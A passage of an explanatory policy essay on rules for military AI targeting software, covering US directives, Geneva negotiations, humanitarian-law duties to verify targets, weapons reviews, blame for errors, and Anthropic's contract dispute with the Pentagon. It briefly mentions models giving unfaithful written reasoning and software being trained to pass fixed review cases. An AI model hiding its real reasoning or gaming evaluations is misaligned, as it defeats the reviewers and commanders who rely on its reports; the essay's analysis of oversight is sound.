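The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, so the outcome reflects the consensus rule more than the balance of opinion. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Even a binding protocol would probably have required only system-level understanding, and only of weapons that can attack by themselves.

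### Rules for weapons and not for advice

The most serious gap in the American rules concerns software like the Maven Smart System. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected such software on the assumption that it preserves human judgement as long as a person approves each strike. But the software has already selected and ranked the targets that person sees.

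The directive does cover some targeting software, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. It applies if a tank's own computer marks enemy vehicles on the gunner's screen, but apparently not if a separate program marks the same vehicles on a map at headquarters and an officer sends the coordinates to the tank. The person approving the attack may need to know the same things about the software in both cases.

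The Geneva definition might cover some of this software by accident. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The adopted text refers more loosely to components "operating together", although the chair said the meaning had not changed. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may assess it, and any of several weapons may attack it. Because the definition depends on what the combination can do, Sari thinks a component that is not itself a weapon might still count as part of one.

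Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. Under their proposal, a named person would be accountable for each attack that relied on AI to generate targets, and operators would carefully review every such target at each stage. Lawyers would review the software as they review weapons. The Pentagon would also preserve logs and the written reasoning of language models, and buy only systems that produce faithful reasoning and come with a statement of any limits on how far people can interpret them.

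The demand for careful review is more realistic than it may sound. Suppose that all 13,000 targets struck in the 38-day campaign in Iran had come from AI and each had received six ten-minute reviews. The reviews would have taken 13,000 hours, or about 342 hours a day, which is the work of about 43 people on eight-hour shifts. A military large enough to run that campaign can staff these reviews, though they might delay urgent strikes.

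The demand for faithful reasoning is much harder to meet. Models often fell short of it in Anthropic's experiment with planted hints, and no supplier can yet guarantee it. A strict requirement might therefore exclude every available model, while a loose one would encourage suppliers to make promises they can't keep. Preserving the logs is a better first step. Investigators could not tell whether anyone had used Maven before the 2024 strike in Iraq. A log would have shown them any use of a model, even if the reasoning it recorded was unfaithful.

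Congress has begun to act on some of this. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next year's act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft, which covers autonomous weapons and military AI, would write the directive's review process into law, require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

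The draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The data requirement could provide much of the missing information about where data came from, if it included dates and applied to decision-support systems. The logic requirement suits software with written rules, like Patriot's, better than a neural network. A developer could comply by storing the network's weights and the score it gave each building, but even a complete record of these would not explain the scores. An investigator could still use the record to run the same network on altered images to see how the scores change.

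A committee draft becomes law only if both houses pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Several Democrats introduced rival bills, and the House proposal for a non-AI check on every AI-generated target would apply most directly to decision-support systems. The draft relies on the operational test office to make sure that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

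The Pentagon has been loosening its rules. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in a statute. The strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced new models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but named no office to ensure it. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers and object mainly that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It now matters more whether a requirement that operators understand a system is in a directive or a statute, because the board cannot waive a statute.

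### What it takes to verify a target

International humanitarian law is older than these rules and binds states more firmly. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept that attackers must take feasible precautions. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

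Sullivan thinks a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing the basis of a recommendation. He notes that the same article also requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which some interpret to mean they must stay aware of the situation at all times. He thinks this includes knowing what information made someone a target and what military advantage the attack was supposed to bring.

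Sullivan's conclusion goes further than the text of the law. Article 57 is about verifying the target, which a person can often do without knowing how the software works. Canada's standard for judging military advantage, which Sullivan quotes in support, is an "honest and reasonable expectation". The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal likewise considered whether an attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the target was a combatant. Both standards require good grounds for a belief, which can include test results.

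But nobody can judge whether it is reasonable to rely on a program without some idea of how often it is wrong. Take the building that the program marked as a command post with 87% confidence. In a case of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not being used for military action. A commander who sees only the 87% may feel little doubt. If scores of 87% have in practice been right only 60% of the time, there is a great deal of doubt, and the commander needs to know that to apply the rule. The law sets no percentage, but system-level understanding is close to a legal necessity for anyone who relies heavily on the software.

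A new piece of evidence can change the picture more than an explanation would. Suppose the commander sends a drone to look for sentries, and sentries are visible at 90% of command posts but only 10% of other buildings. The odds that the building is a command post start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the drone sees sentries, the odds become

1.5 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 13.5

which is a probability of about 93%. If it sees none, the odds fall to 1.5 × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. The commander has learned a great deal about the building and nothing about the neural network.

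This calculation is valid only if the drone's evidence is new. If the program had marked the building because of the same sentries, the commander would be counting them twice, and the true probability would still be near 60%. So the commander needs to know which data the program used, and perhaps roughly what it responded to, to choose an independent check. This is the best legal argument for providing some information about individual cases, though it calls for much less than a full account of the network's reasoning.

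The word "feasible" also makes the duty depend on what is available. If a commander planning a strike for next week can check the date of an image with one click, there is no excuse for not doing so. The same would be true of a reliable explanation if it were as easy to get, so the duty could grow as the technology improves. Where no reliable explanation exists, the law can't require one, but the commander must still carry out the checks that are possible. If none of them resolves the doubt, the commander must not attack.

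Sullivan's argument is stronger for proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, and a commander can rely on the estimate if its error rate is known. Whether ten deaths would be excessive is a value judgement. Germany has taken the position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If a program combined the estimate and the value judgement into an approval to strike, the commander would need to know what value its developers had placed on a civilian life. The program's track record could not show whether its value judgements were sound, because there are no right answers to compare them with. The safest approach is to limit the program to the factual estimate and leave the value judgement to a person.

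### Reviewing weapons that keep changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own rules. Whether decision-support software is a "means or method of warfare" is disputed. The answer affects who has to understand the software, because a weapons review gives lawyers a reason to ask for test results before anyone uses it.

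Sari warns that the broad Geneva definition might require reviews of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Reviewing every such device would waste lawyers' time. A narrower rule could cover any software that proposes a person or object for attack, which would include the Maven Smart System and Lavender but not the weather station.

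Explanations are more useful to reviewers and other testers than to commanders, because testers have weeks instead of minutes. If explanations suggest that a network relies on parked vehicles, reviewers can test it on farm depots, then approve it for open desert and forbid its use in farming areas. An unfaithful explanation would do less damage in a review than in an operations room, because the test would show whether the network did rely on parked vehicles.

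A review also covers only the version that the lawyers saw. Developers updated Maven in 90-day cycles while the 18th Airborne Corps was testing it, and Kane and Chaudhry note that general-purpose models change constantly, which makes a single test before deployment obsolete. Lawyers could hardly repeat a full review every month. The Pentagon could keep a fixed set of difficult cases, run each new version on them, and send the software back to the lawyers only if the results changed by more than a set amount. Developers should not see the cases, or they might train the software to pass them.

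### Who answers for a mistake

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons could make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers a weapon that chooses whom to attack and kills people it should not have killed. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they cannot control what it later learns. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the victims. The machine chose them, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that no one can fairly be held responsible and, because he believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, that using such weapons would be wrong.

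Sparrow's argument depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. If tests show that a drone mistakes tractors for tanks 5% of the time, a commander who sends 100 drones over farmland has chosen to accept those mistakes, just as a commander who fires inaccurate artillery accepts that some shells will miss. The argument is stronger for a weapon that fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. System-level understanding therefore narrows the responsibility gap, as does a rule against using weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

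Other replies draw on how armies already divide responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that soldiers also act within limits set by their superiors, and that responsibility can be divided similarly between commanders and developers. The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. The doctrine doesn't fit machines exactly, because a machine has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime for which the commander could be liable.

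The standard of "should have known" is still a good model for a rule about AI. A commander who had read that the program marks a third of farm depots as command posts, and approved strikes on farms without further checks, would be responsible for taking a known risk. A commander who approved the same strikes without opening the report would also be responsible, because he or she should have known. If the supplier had hidden the test results, much of the blame would move to the supplier, and perhaps to the officials who bought the software without asking for the results. For such a rule to work, armed forces need to make sure the information reaches the commander in writing, because "should have known" is otherwise very hard to prove.

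The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's human operator to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver. She argues that the operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

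The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the officer in Patriot's second shootdown fits her description well. Other cases fit it less well. The Navy withdrew its letter of censure over the Vincennes, and no punishment has been publicly announced for the Minab strike. When many people share a mistake, the nearest operator may be blamed, but it is at least as common for nobody to be.

In 1999, before modern AI, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had identified the wrong building, and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee reviewing the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor held that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to prosecute senior leaders, because another agency had given them false information. The CIA dismissed one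 officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation.

Explainable software would not have closed this gap, because every step of the process that led to the embassy was already open to inspection. Decision-support systems add another point at which each person can reasonably say they relied on somebody else. Naming an accountable officer for each AI-generated target, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would prevent that. But it would also make that officer an ideal crumple zone unless they had the time and information to check the target and the authority to refuse it. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do whether or not any individual is guilty, so victims can be compensated before individual guilt is settled.

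### Anthropic's attempt to set limits

Companies that supply AI might use their contracts to fill some of any gaps left by law and policy, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use its model Claude to spy on Americans or in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. The request followed reports that the military had used Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which excluded it from defence contracting, and Anthropic sued.

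By the autumn, the courts had reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal court in California found in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

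The opacity that troubles operators also gives the security argument some force. A customer that can't inspect a model's workings can't easily tell whether the supplier has changed how it behaves in certain situations. The Brennan Center describes a related problem from 2025, when the Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" and that it couldn't tell whether unauthorised people had access to the system's data. But every supplier of a proprietary model has this kind of influence, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail, which is a good reason to listen when it advises against a particular use.

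Anthropic's limits would have gone further than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after a review. But like the directive, the limit on autonomous weapons did not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve. The military used Claude this way in Iran, where it generated and ranked targets within the Maven Smart System and people approved the strikes. Even if the Pentagon had accepted every condition, an analyst looking at a list of targets ranked by Claude would have gained no new right to know the basis of the ranking.

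The dispute suggests that a supplier can refuse to sell but has little power to set limits while other companies will sell without them. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies with advanced models cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If Congress wrote the same limits into law, they would apply whichever company the Pentagon chose.
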